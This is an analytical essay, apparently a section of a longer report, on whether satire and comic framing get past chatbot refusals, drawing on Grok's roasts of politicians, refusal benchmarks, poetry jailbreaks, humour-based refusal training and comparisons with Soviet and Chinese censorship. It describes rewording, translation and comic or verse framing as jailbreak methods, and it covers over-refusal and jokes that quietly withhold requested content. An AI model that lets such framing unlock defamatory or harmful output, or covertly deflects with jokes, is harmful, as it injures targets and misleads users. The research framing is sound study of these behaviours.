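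We would most like to know whether Grok would have refused a serious request for an attack on Islam or Hinduism. Its record on other contentious subjects suggests that it often wouldn't have. Grok 3 complied with 96.2% of SpeechMap's requests, compared with an average of 71.3% for all the models, and Grok 4 Fast wrote every ordinary flyer and limerick that the Oversight Board requested. Comic framing can make little difference to whether a model complies when the model already refuses so few requests.

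SpeechMap scored Grok 4.20 at 98.2% when it reasoned before answering but only 62.6% when it didn't. If the version replying to people on X in March behaved more like the non-reasoning one, it would have refused many serious requests, and vulgar ones might have succeeded where those failed. Nobody seems to have compared serious and vulgar requests on X at the time.

### Roasts of politicians

On 10 March, two days after Sky's report, an X user asked Grok in German for a vulgar roast of Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister. Reuters reports that Grok produced expletives about the minister and her work, then offered to write something more extreme or go after somebody else. Since Grok offered to continue, the comic framing probably did not have to overcome a refusal.

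A Swiss article in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1437*, a collection of press reports on the case, calls such roasts the latest gimmick on X. The post no longer appears on X. Politicians in other countries had complained about Grok before. In July 2025 Poland's digitisation minister said he would ask the European Commission to investigate its insults to Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk.

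Keller-Sutter filed a criminal complaint for defamation and insult, and Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint* reports that prosecutors in Bern opened an investigation. Her complaint asks them to investigate the user who requested the roast and also whether the people responsible at X made Grok available knowing, or even intending, that others could use it to commit crimes. If they did know, the company would find it hard to argue that the user had tricked its model.

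## Whether the joke delivers what was refused, and how to test it

Most of the figures for satire in the previous sections are refusal rates. They don't show whether the model's satire includes the accusation the user wanted, such as that a minister gave a bridge contract to his brother's firm, or is just a limerick about the minister's weight.

Suppose a researcher collects 200 accusations like the one about the bridge and asks a model for each one twice, once directly and once as satire. The table gives invented results.

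| | Direct request | Satire |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 200 |
| Refusals | 120 (60%) | 60 (30%) |
| Answers | 80 | 140 |
| Answers containing the accusation | 80 | 70 |
| Delivery rate | 40% | 35% |

The delivery rate is the share of all requests that produce the accusation:

delivery rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of answers containing the accusation.

For satire, this is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. Asking for satire halved the refusals, but the user was slightly less likely to get the accusation than with a direct request. To match the direct requests, 80 of the 140 satirical answers (57%) would have needed to contain it.

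Something similar happened in a real test, though it involved harmful requests and no jokes. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent five models 370 harmful requests in their original wording and in four rewordings. They scored each reply separately for refusal and for usable harmful content. When they turned the requests into indirect or hypothetical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 61.6%, but the share of all replies with usable harmful content also fell, from 14.9% to 7.3%. Among replies that weren't refusals, that share fell from about half to about a fifth. An indirect question may invite a more general answer.

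Fewer refusals can also mean more harmful content. Translating the requests into Chinese lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 89.2% to 80.8% and raised its rate of harmful replies from 7.6% to 13.5%. Zhou and colleagues cut the replies off at 256 tokens, roughly 200 English words, so they could have missed harmful material after that point.

### What counts as satire

The Oversight Board required only one unflattering reference in a limerick, and other rules would have given different results. Suppose 100 requests for a limerick about the bridge contract produce 10 plain refusals, 15 limericks praising the minister, 15 neutral ones, 40 that mock his vanity and 20 that mention the contract.

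| What the scorer accepts as an answer | Answers | Apparent refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply without a refusal phrase | 90 | 10% |
| Any limerick with an unflattering reference | 60 | 40% |
| Only limericks that mention the contract | 20 | 80% |

The Board's rule suited its purpose because its requests named a target and let the model choose the criticism. For the same reason, the Board's results can't show whether a model would make a particular accusation in verse.

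Searching for refusal phrases works especially badly on political requests. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) found that it failed on the Chinese models they studied, which often responded with official talking points instead of an apology. They instead gave a model judge a list of twelve kinds of refusal, including feigned ignorance, moral lectures, extreme vagueness and praise in place of criticism. In one of their examples, a user asks about Xi Jinping's most controversial decisions and the model praises his record on poverty and the environment. By this standard, one Qwen model refused 92% of 340 sensitive questions about Chinese politics.

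The list was written for serious questions, so a researcher would have to adapt it for satire. Satirists often praise their targets ironically, so a judge might mistake a mock tribute for a real one and record a refusal. A judge who knows that the user asked for satire might instead find irony in a sincere tribute. The list also includes nonsensical replies, which makes sense for corrupted output but could wrongly include a good deal of comic verse.

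Model judges have other weaknesses. According to *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), they overrate replies that promise a step-by-step guide and then provide nothing. A comic equivalent would be a reply that promises a savage limerick and then offers a gentle one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that different judges often disagree about the same text, and that its style can affect how consistent a judge is. A judge comparing jokes with essays may therefore make more mistakes on one than on the other.

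### Jokes that replace a refusal

Developers can also train a model to withhold things by joking. Some jailbreaks work by suppressing stock refusal phrases, so Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HumorReject*, used humor to make models less dependent on those phrases. They trained the model to prefer a funny, harmless reply to a harmful one for 200 harmful requests, and a normal reply to a funny one for 200 ordinary requests, so that it wouldn't joke all the time.

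They then gave a small Llama model 100 other harmful requests. Before the training, it explicitly refused 96% of them, and 97% of its replies were safe. Afterwards, it refused 2%, and all of its replies were safe. When asked how to make a bomb, it gave a recipe for "laughing powder" made of tickles and giggles. The model withheld slightly more than before, so counting only refusals would wrongly suggest that the training had removed nearly all its guardrails.

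Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal is Not Safety! Benchmarking Latent Safety Risks of LLM-Driven Content Humorization*, tried this defence on six newer models. On average, refusals fell from 87% to 30%, while safe replies rose from 92% to 97%. Refusals fell from 76% to 4% for the Chinese model Doubao 2.1, but only from 92% to 82% for GPT-5.6.

In these experiments, the joke is a way of censoring the answer. Few people would object when the request is for bomb instructions, but if a developer used the same method on political criticism, users might not notice. Someone who asks seriously for instructions and gets a recipe for tickles knows that the model has withheld something. But if a user asks for satire about the bridge contract and gets a joke about the minister's waistline, the joke is still about the right person, so the user may conclude only that the model isn't very funny.

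Wu and colleagues used the method only on harmful requests. But a model could learn the same habit without anyone intending it, for example if the people grading its jokes consistently preferred gentle ones.

### Harm that the user did not request

A comic answer can also contain something worse than the direct answer would have. A model asked to satirise the bridge contract might leave out the contract and make fun of the minister's ethnic group.

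*Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) compared serious news headlines with satirical versions written by three models. A model judge found stereotypes in 8.5% of the originals and 13.8% of GPT-4's versions. These percentages are consistent with 8 and 13 headlines out of 94, so chance could explain GPT-4's increase on its own. For ChatGPT-3.5 and a Mistral model, the share was roughly double that of the originals. The judge also called about 82% of the serious headlines toxic, which suggests that it counted unpleasant news as toxic, so its toxicity scores are weak evidence about the satire.

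In a larger experiment, Dogra and colleagues gave six open models the beginnings of 10,000 jokes and asked for punchlines. The beginnings contained no stereotypes, but about 55% of the completed jokes did. The share would probably be much lower for ordinary requests, because all the beginnings came from jokes that originally had stereotyped punchlines. Asking for inoffensive jokes reduced the share from 61% to 44% for one model and from 61% to 52% for another, but toxicity hardly changed.

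Models may use stereotypes because audiences reward them. Stereotypes appeared in 20.5% of the GPT-4 satirical headlines that raters found funny and 9.1% of the rest. The numbers are again small, but training a model on what people laugh at could well lead it to use more stereotypes.

Cui and colleagues studied a slightly different task, making plain text funny. Their test, HumorSafe, starts with jokes from which a model has removed the humour. The researchers show another model one of these plain texts with the original joke, then ask it to make a second plain text funny in the same way. They compared this with ordinary joke-writing, in which the model continues an existing joke. The table gives averages for five models, with mild and severe cases combined.

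| Task | Toxic replies | Stereotyped replies |
|---|---|---|
| Continue an existing joke | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| Make a new plain text funny | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| Make the plain text from the example funny | 14.3% | 8.5% |

The last row is weak evidence, because the model had already seen the original joke and could copy it. In new text, toxicity rose by nearly five percentage points, while stereotypes stayed about the same overall. Cui and colleagues also report that the funny versions were more toxic and more stereotyped than the plain texts they came from, so the models added some toxicity and stereotyping of their own.

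However, the example given to each model was a plain text turned into a harmful joke. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn this behavior from a single example, and an ordinary user who supplies no example might see less of it. The plain texts may also not have been very plain, since the judge rated 63% of those in the second row as amusing.

Cui and colleagues looked for evidence outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another. Other researchers had already sorted more than 30,000 posts by subject and toxicity, and Cui and colleagues labelled each one as humorous or not. Humorous posts were more likely to be unsafe, and more than half of the unsafe posts about politics were humorous.

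This doesn't show that humour made the posts unsafe. An agent may write something nasty as a joke that it would otherwise have written seriously, and nobody had the same agents write serious versions for comparison. The difference was also especially large in a category called "edgy", a word people often use for a kind of humour, so the choice of labels may explain part of the difference.

Cui and colleagues also surveyed 45 stand-up comedians from a community that performs in Chinese and English. Most (71.1%) used AI to polish or review their scripts, and 46.7% used it to find ideas. Of those who used AI, 31.4% had run into safety refusals when they submitted material (25.7% occasionally and 5.7% often). The 31.4% figure is consistent with 11 people out of 35.

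Cui and colleagues think the refusals may mean that comedians have trouble recognising unsafe material. They could equally be over-refusals, which the comedians in the Edinburgh workshops complained about. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without the scripts. The comedians who had met refusals were keener than the others to use AI more, but this may only be because the most enthusiastic users submit the most material.

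### An experiment that would isolate comic framing

A good test would use accusations that are lawful and well documented, so that a model has no reason to refuse over accuracy. The researcher would state each accusation in full and ask for a short text that makes it. One version would ask for the text directly, another would ask for satire, and a third would ask for something serious but about as unusual as satire, such as an entry in a ship's log. Public collections of chatbot conversations could show how often people ask for each. None of the versions should mention a protest or a campaign, because that can make refusals more likely whatever the style.

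The ship's log helps show whether satire reduces refusals because it is funny or because it is unusual. Suppose that, in the invented example, the model also answers 140 of 200 requests for a log entry, and 126 of the answers contain the accusation. The refusal rate is 30%, the same as for satire, but the delivery rate is 63%. The researcher should then conclude that an unusual style reduces refusals whether or not it is funny, and that satire loses much of the content. If the model had instead refused 60% of the log requests, as it did the direct requests, the researcher should attribute satire's lower refusal rate to humour.

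To score the content, the researcher could show each answer to people who haven't seen the request and ask what, if anything, it accuses the minister of. Only some of these readers should already know about the bridge contract. Those who do can recognize the accusation in a limerick about a bridge that "stays in the family", much as Soviet adults understood the poem about the starling, but the others can't. Results from both groups are worth reporting, because a user may want to inform strangers or only to amuse friends. The readers should also note any insult or stereotype that the user didn't ask for.

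Much of the procedure could follow Zhou and colleagues. They wrote every version in advance, so that all the models received identical text, and checked that the rewordings kept the original meaning. A person scored 185 of the replies without seeing the model judge's verdicts, and mostly agreed with them. A test of satire should run this check separately on comic and serious replies.

The researcher should compare the versions one accusation at a time, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In Zhou and colleagues' test, average rates moved little. Yet for each model, between 5% and 13% of the harmful requests got a safe reply in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one rewording. Random variation doesn't seem to explain this, because no request went from safe to unsafe when they sent the original wording to two of the models five times with randomness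 set to the minimum. A test of satire at ordinary randomness settings should still repeat every request.

Rewording can also cause refusals. Zhou and colleagues ran the same procedure on 250 harmless requests. For 6% to 18% of them, depending on the model, the model answered the original but refused at least one rewording. A test of satire therefore needs some accusations that no model should refuse to make, for example that a king who died five centuries ago spent too much on palaces. If a model won't satirise even that king, it is probably refusing satire in general.

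The test would also have to be fairly large. With 200 requests of each kind, the fall in refusals from 60% to 30% is far too big to be chance, but the fall in delivery from 40% to 35% could be. If we treat the requests as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in delivery runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 4. The researcher could say that satire reduced refusals, but not whether it made the accusation harder or easier to get. The test would need nearly 1,500 requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference.

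## Where the comparison with state censorship holds and where it fails

Even if an experiment proved that satire gets past a model's refusals, the reasons might have little in common with why jokes got past Soviet censors. Several writers have compared the two situations, usually by pointing to similarities between the speakers, but the censors, the listeners and the risks need comparing too.

### Earlier uses of the comparison

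Scott published his theory of the hidden transcript in 1990, and people later applied it to the internet. In early 2009, Chinese users were sharing songs and videos about the Grass Mud Horse, an invented animal whose name sounds like an obscene insult in Chinese. It defends its grassland against river crabs, which stand for censorship. That March, Global Voices (2009) translated a Chinese commentary that cited Scott's research and described such spoofs as weapons of the weak and a hidden transcript.

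Hopkins reports that many Chinese commenters disagreed with this kind of reading and thought the animal was more a joke than a protest. Both sides may be right, since people who shared the song for fun would have made it harder for officials to identify those who meant it politically.

*Why the everyday is essential* (De Kloet and Poell, 2026) cites six earlier studies that used Scott's ideas to understand online dissent under authoritarian governments. One treats rumours as hidden transcripts. Another does the same for *diaosi* (roughly "loser"), a label Chinese internet users mockingly apply to themselves.

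Comparisons with language models are more recent. After Bisconti and colleagues published their poetry experiments, flyingpenguin's blog post *“Adversarial poetry” bypassed AI safety 62% of the time* likened the poems to court jesters' jokes and to verse that Soviet censors missed. Art Crime Archive's *Poetic Justice* also compares them to poems that carried political criticism past censors. *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics* (Keturakis, 2026) describes jailbreaks as a creative form of resistance in which users pretend to be stupid. A master's dissertation, *Power at the prompt*, uses Michel Foucault's term "counter-conduct", meaning resistance to being governed in a particular way.

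*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) defends a different kind of jailbreak, in which social media users try to expose accounts they suspect are run by a language model. It calls this a civic practice that can help people resist misinformation. The users are opposing whoever operates the account, and the model's developer may not be involved. The paper also warns that a bot that withstands the attempt may pass for a human.

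The blog posts rely mainly on one real similarity, that a speaker can use an unusual style to get past a control that would stop a plain statement. This similarity concerns only what the speaker does.

### Who does what

| | Political joke under censorship | Comic request to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The teller, usually repeating someone else's joke | The user makes the request and the model writes the joke |
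| Who censors | Officials, editors and police, with help from informers | The developer, through training, filters and standing instructions |
| Who listens | Friends, colleagues or readers | The user, and nobody else unless the user shares the joke |
| What is hidden | The joke's author or its meaning, from the authorities | Often nothing, though a user may disguise a harmful purpose |
| Who bears the risk | The teller | The user risks little before sharing the joke, while the developer risks complaints and fines |

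The closest match, in the second row, is that both kinds of censor react to wording as well as content. Yadav and colleagues note that keyword filters often misclassify critical speech, such as activists' calls to action, and that users respond by inventing new wording. Moderation systems based on language models consider more context, but they still confuse using an offensive term with mentioning it, so they sometimes flag posts that argue against abuse. A model that refuses a request in prose and fulfils it in verse makes a similar mistake. It is more like a keyword filter than like the human censors in China, who King and colleagues thought were not fooled by clever phrasing.

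Both kinds of censor also tolerate some mockery, but for different reasons. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who worked with King on those studies, explains one of the government's reasons in an interview, *Molly Roberts on Censored* (Chen, 2020). If people are too frightened to complain, the government doesn't find out what is wrong and can't fix it.

A developer doesn't need complaints for that purpose. Liu and colleagues argue that a company enforcing a government's rules has reason to be stricter than the government, because it may face a penalty for a forbidden answer but not for an unnecessary refusal. That would explain why Chinese models refuse criticism that Chinese censors mostly leave online, though they did not test this explanation. Customers dislike unnecessary refusals, so where no government threatens a developer, competition may lead it to refuse less.

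### Censorship as friction

In *Censored* (2018), Roberts argues that China's internet censorship works well even though users can get around much of it. She distinguishes three methods. Fear deters people by threatening punishment. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more troublesome to find. Flooding distracts people from a subject by adding large amounts of other material.

Censorship through fear works only if people know what they must not say, which draws attention to the forbidden topic, and the threat can make them angry. Friction, such as a slow page or a missing search result, avoids both problems because a user may blame a technical fault and look at something else. Roberts therefore compares censorship to a tax on information. A cigarette tax reduces sales without stopping anyone from buying cigarettes. Similarly, a small inconvenience can have a large effect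 on how much political news people read, because most aren't very interested in it. Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* says this censorship "nudges — but does not force" most users away.

Roberts's main example is the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites. People can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country. Colombo summarises a 2015 survey of urban residents that Roberts analyses in the book. About 60% had used the internet, and 52% of those, or 31% of everyone surveyed, knew that the firewall existed and that there were ways around it. Only 5% of everyone surveyed had ever got past it, or about one in six of those who knew it was possible.

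Refusals could work in the same way. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for a satirical poem about a minister and it refuses 600 of them. If 500 of those give up and the other 100 successfully reword the request, every attempt to get past the refusal has worked, but half of the 1,000 still have no poem. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that refusals have little effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many ordinary users give up, and jailbreak studies don't record this.

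Unlike friction, an open refusal shows users that the model is withholding something. In the interview *China is weaponizing online distraction*, Roberts tells Farrell that friction and flooding redirect people without making the censorship obvious. A deflection does this too, and a user who doesn't notice it has no particular reason to ask again.

Friction also tends to fail in a crisis, when people badly want information, and when it keeps them from entertainment. Roberts found that VPN downloads rose sharply after China blocked Instagram. People wanted their photographs back, but the same software also gave them access to Twitter and Wikipedia. Jokes are entertainment too, so a model that refuses harmless ones may teach people to get around its refusals. They could then use the same methods for other requests, though nobody knows how often this happens.

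### The censor writes the joke

Loseff's censor read other people's texts and could miss what an author had hidden in them. A model that writes a limerick about a minister's crooked bridge contract has to use the accusation to write it, so the accusation can't be hidden from the model. If the model would have refused to make the same accusation in prose, the failure is in how it selects what to refuse, as in Meguimtsop and Acuna's experiments.

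This difference disappears when a filter separate from the model does the censoring. Fortune (2025) reports that when users of DeepSeek's app asked its R1 model about the history of Tiananmen Square, the model began to write an account of the 1989 massacre. The app then deleted the text and displayed a message saying that the subject was beyond its scope. The same thing happened with questions about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whom the Chinese government has persecuted. Such a filter could miss a coded answer, much as a censor missed the insults in Belinkov's book.

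A user can also hide the political meaning from the model. The user could ask for a children's poem about a starling that flies abroad, then post it during a wave of emigration, when readers would understand it as the Soviet readers did. The model would have written an Aesopian text with nothing in the request to show that it was one. But the user wouldn't have got past a refusal, because the model had no reason to refuse.

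### A joke with no audience

When one Soviet worker told another a joke about Lenin, each learned something about the other that was dangerous to say openly. A person who asks a model to mock the president already thinks the president deserves it. They don't need a coded signal to find out whether the model agrees, and they would learn nothing about other citizens if it did.

Liu and colleagues summarise research showing why people who dislike a government may not protest. Protesting is risky if few others join in, and where people hide their opinions, nobody can tell how many would. Visible criticism reduces this uncertainty. Abir and colleagues found that satirical images in the Bangladeshi uprising also created a group of people who understood the references and knew that others did. But however many people ask a chatbot for a limerick about the same president, none of them finds out that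 the others have asked.

The argument works less well for facts than for opinions. A user who asks for satire about a minister may learn of a scandal from the reply, whereas Loseff thought Aesopian writers rarely told their readers anything new. The argument fails completely for dangerous instructions, because someone who uses a joke to ask for them wants information they don't have. The political jokes and jailbreaks that researchers usually study therefore do nearly opposite things, since a jailbreak gives one person new information and a joke lets people share an opinion they already hold.

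### Records and punishments

A spoken joke under state censorship left no record unless someone reported it, whereas a chatbot's provider can keep the request, the reply and the user's account details. Prindle Institute (2026) compares chatbots to a maid who notices lipstick on her employer's collar because he doesn't think she matters enough to hide it from her. People may speak freely to a chatbot for the same reason. But the maid could keep the secret to herself, while a company collects what people tell the chatbot. In Scott's terms, the user has revealed the hidden transcript to a powerful organisation.

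Private talk can change when somebody records it, as on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Between 2016 and 2018, de Kloet and Poell followed four WeChat groups for six months each and interviewed 15 users. The most outspoken group consisted of 36 table tennis players, mostly retired men. One member wrote that the Communist Party claimed to serve the people but was really a line of eternal emperors. More often, one member would make a critical remark and another would immediately post an unrelated joke. De Kloet and Poell call this "discursive derailment" and think it helped make the criticism less conspicuous.

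Here the joke hides criticism by changing the subject, whereas a Soviet joke usually contained the criticism. The study can't show that this protected anyone, since software searching for forbidden words would find the remark whatever came after it. In 2017 the government made the administrators of chat groups liable for unlawful messages. One interviewee said people then became reluctant to discuss sensitive subjects, and that when somebody raised one, another member would warn that it wasn't suitable. De Kloet and Poell conclude that hidden transcripts are more vulnerable online than earlier scholars thought. Conversations with chatbots should be at least as vulnerable wherever the authorities can obtain the records.

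Elsewhere, a record may do the user no harm. A refused user normally loses a few seconds and perhaps, after repeated violations, an account, while Waterlow's Soviet joke-tellers usually lost ten years. This is probably the largest difference between the two situations, and it makes "resistance" seem too strong a word for such a user's attempts to get a rude poem from a chatbot.

Users again risk punishment by the state when they publish the result. In May 2025 Indonesian police arrested an art student for making and posting an AI-generated picture of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. According to The Jakarta Post's *Police release ITB student arrested over indecent meme* (2025), police released her a few days later, after appeals from her and her parents, and said that she and her family had apologised. They did not drop the charges. *The Creator of the Jokowi-Prabowo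 Meme Must Not Be Criminalized!*, a statement from the regional digital rights group SAFEnet, says that she faced up to 12 years in prison. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Satire is protected speech* (2025) pointed out that the picture was still on social media, so the authorities had acted against the student without removing the joke.

In July 2026 police in the Indian state of Odisha arrested a 19-year-old over AI-generated videos and pictures of the state's chief minister. IANS's *Odisha* (2026) reports that officers found the material during routine patrols of social media, on an Instagram account with "funny boy" in its name. The police allege obscene language and vulgar gestures, so they may not see this as a case about satire.

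In both cases the police acted because of what someone had posted. Asking for a joke is usually separate from publishing it, but a user who asks Grok for a roast on X does both at once, because the reply appears in public. The Swiss finance minister could therefore direct a complaint at a person whose only act was to ask for the roast.

Telling the police that a machine wrote the joke is unlikely to help much more than telling them that a friend did. Watermarks may also make it easier to check whether a model wrote a joke. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had begun to watermark the text its models write, and that Google appeared to be doing something similar. A text watermark is a slight bias in the choice of words that software can detect. It needn't identify the person who asked for the joke.

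### Whom the refusals protect

Soviet censors protected the country's leadership. A model's refusals may protect a president, but they also protect a schoolgirl from her classmates and a religious minority from people who want to drive it out. Someone who uses a joke to get a model to abuse Hindus has evaded a control, as the Soviet joke-teller did, but Scott's theory gives no reason to call this resistance by the weak. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), which presents a method for weakening or strengthening a model's refusals, acknowledges that either use can be good or bad. A dissident could use the method to obtain banned political material, and a criminal could use it to write fraudulent emails.

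Governments also say that their censorship protects people, and sometimes it does. But a rule against indecency can easily be used for other purposes. The Grass Mud Horse appeared during a Chinese campaign against online smut, which had closed 1,911 websites by 10 February 2009, according to government figures quoted by Global Voices. Douban, a site popular with book and film fans, lost many discussion groups that its users did not consider indecent. A developer's rule against humiliating people could shield a president in the same way. So whether a particular refusal resembles censorship depends on who the target is and how much power they have, as well as on the rule's purpose.

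### Retraining

The Soviet authorities could arrest someone for telling a joke but couldn't make everyone else forget it. A developer that discovers a certain kind of joke gets past its model's refusals can retrain the model and move every user to the new version on the same day. Soviet writers could hope for a lazy or sympathetic censor, or try a different magazine. Users of one chatbot all face much the same guardrails, though they can try again or use another company's product.

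Retraining doesn't always work, and it can't reach every copy of a model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download and run. Liu and colleagues distinguish restrictions in the weights from restrictions in the software that a company runs around its model. Training a model to refuse affects every copy, while a filter in the company's own app doesn't affect downloaded ones. The developer can't recall downloaded copies to correct an unnecessary refusal or stop a jailbreak, though their owners may be able to alter them.

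These restrictions may also be harder for the public to observe. King and colleagues could count deleted posts, but normally only the person who receives a refusal sees it, so outsiders have to send their own requests and hope they resemble what real users ask.

### Models built under state rules

The comparison is much stronger when a government tells the developer what to censor. China requires companies that offer generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. The government sets the limits and private companies turn them into working rules, as they do for social media. The experiment by Liu and colleagues can't show that these regulations make Chinese models so much stricter about China than about other countries, because training text and the companies' own decisions could have contributed.

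Several of the differences are much smaller for a user in China. The refusal protects the rulers, the company that keeps the records is subject to the same government, and the user has reason to fear how those records will be used. The user may also need coded language again. Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life* describes an attempt to get advice about strikes from DeepSeek. It found that the model had useful knowledge, but users had to know how to disguise their questions to get it. Western models were less politically censored but understood Chinese working conditions poorly, partly because their information was out of date.

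Even here, the code works differently from Aesopian language. A Soviet poet wrote for readers who would understand the hidden meaning and hoped the censor would not. The DeepSeek user still has no human audience, and needs the model to interpret the question well enough to answer it without triggering its guardrails.

### Jokes that leave the chat

A user who sends a model's joke to other people gives it an audience. The user is then in the same position as anyone else who passes on a political joke, with the model as ghostwriter. The joke may have to get past a platform's filters, and its readers will have to understand it.

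People have been getting around filters without AI models for years. *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024) is an interview with the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, who studies the substitute words that TikTok users adopt because the platform sometimes deletes or suppresses posts on contentious subjects. She calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship". People still say what they want to say, but they change the words in advance to suit the filter. Not all the people who do this are weak or persecuted, since extremists also use coded words to spread hatred on the same platforms.

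Chinese users have had more practice. The website China Digital Times has published a lexicon of 104 terms from two decades of online speech, and China Books Review prints 20 of them. Pictures can also serve as code. According to de Kloet and Poell, many WeChat users post a picture of a candle on 4 June, the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, sometimes with an irrelevant caption. One of their interviewees, Xiao, joked about the censors without using code, sharing a critical article with a note telling friends to read it before it disappeared. Another interviewee said that material that used to last half an hour now vanished within minutes, and that the system could recognise pictures too.

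A model could help write such jokes, but it can't supply the shared understanding they depend on. Nobody will know what a code word means if the model has just invented it, and censors probably know the well-known ones, since they can consult the same published lists. A new term is most useful in the short period after users have learned it and before censors have, when a model is unlikely to know it unless the user explains it.

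Platforms can also use language models as censors. A model that moderates posts reads jokes rather than writing them, so it doesn't have to express the hidden meaning itself. This puts it in much the same position as Loseff's censor, and it might well miss a joke in a style its training neglected. The jailbreak experiments tested models that answer requests, so they don't measure how often this would happen.
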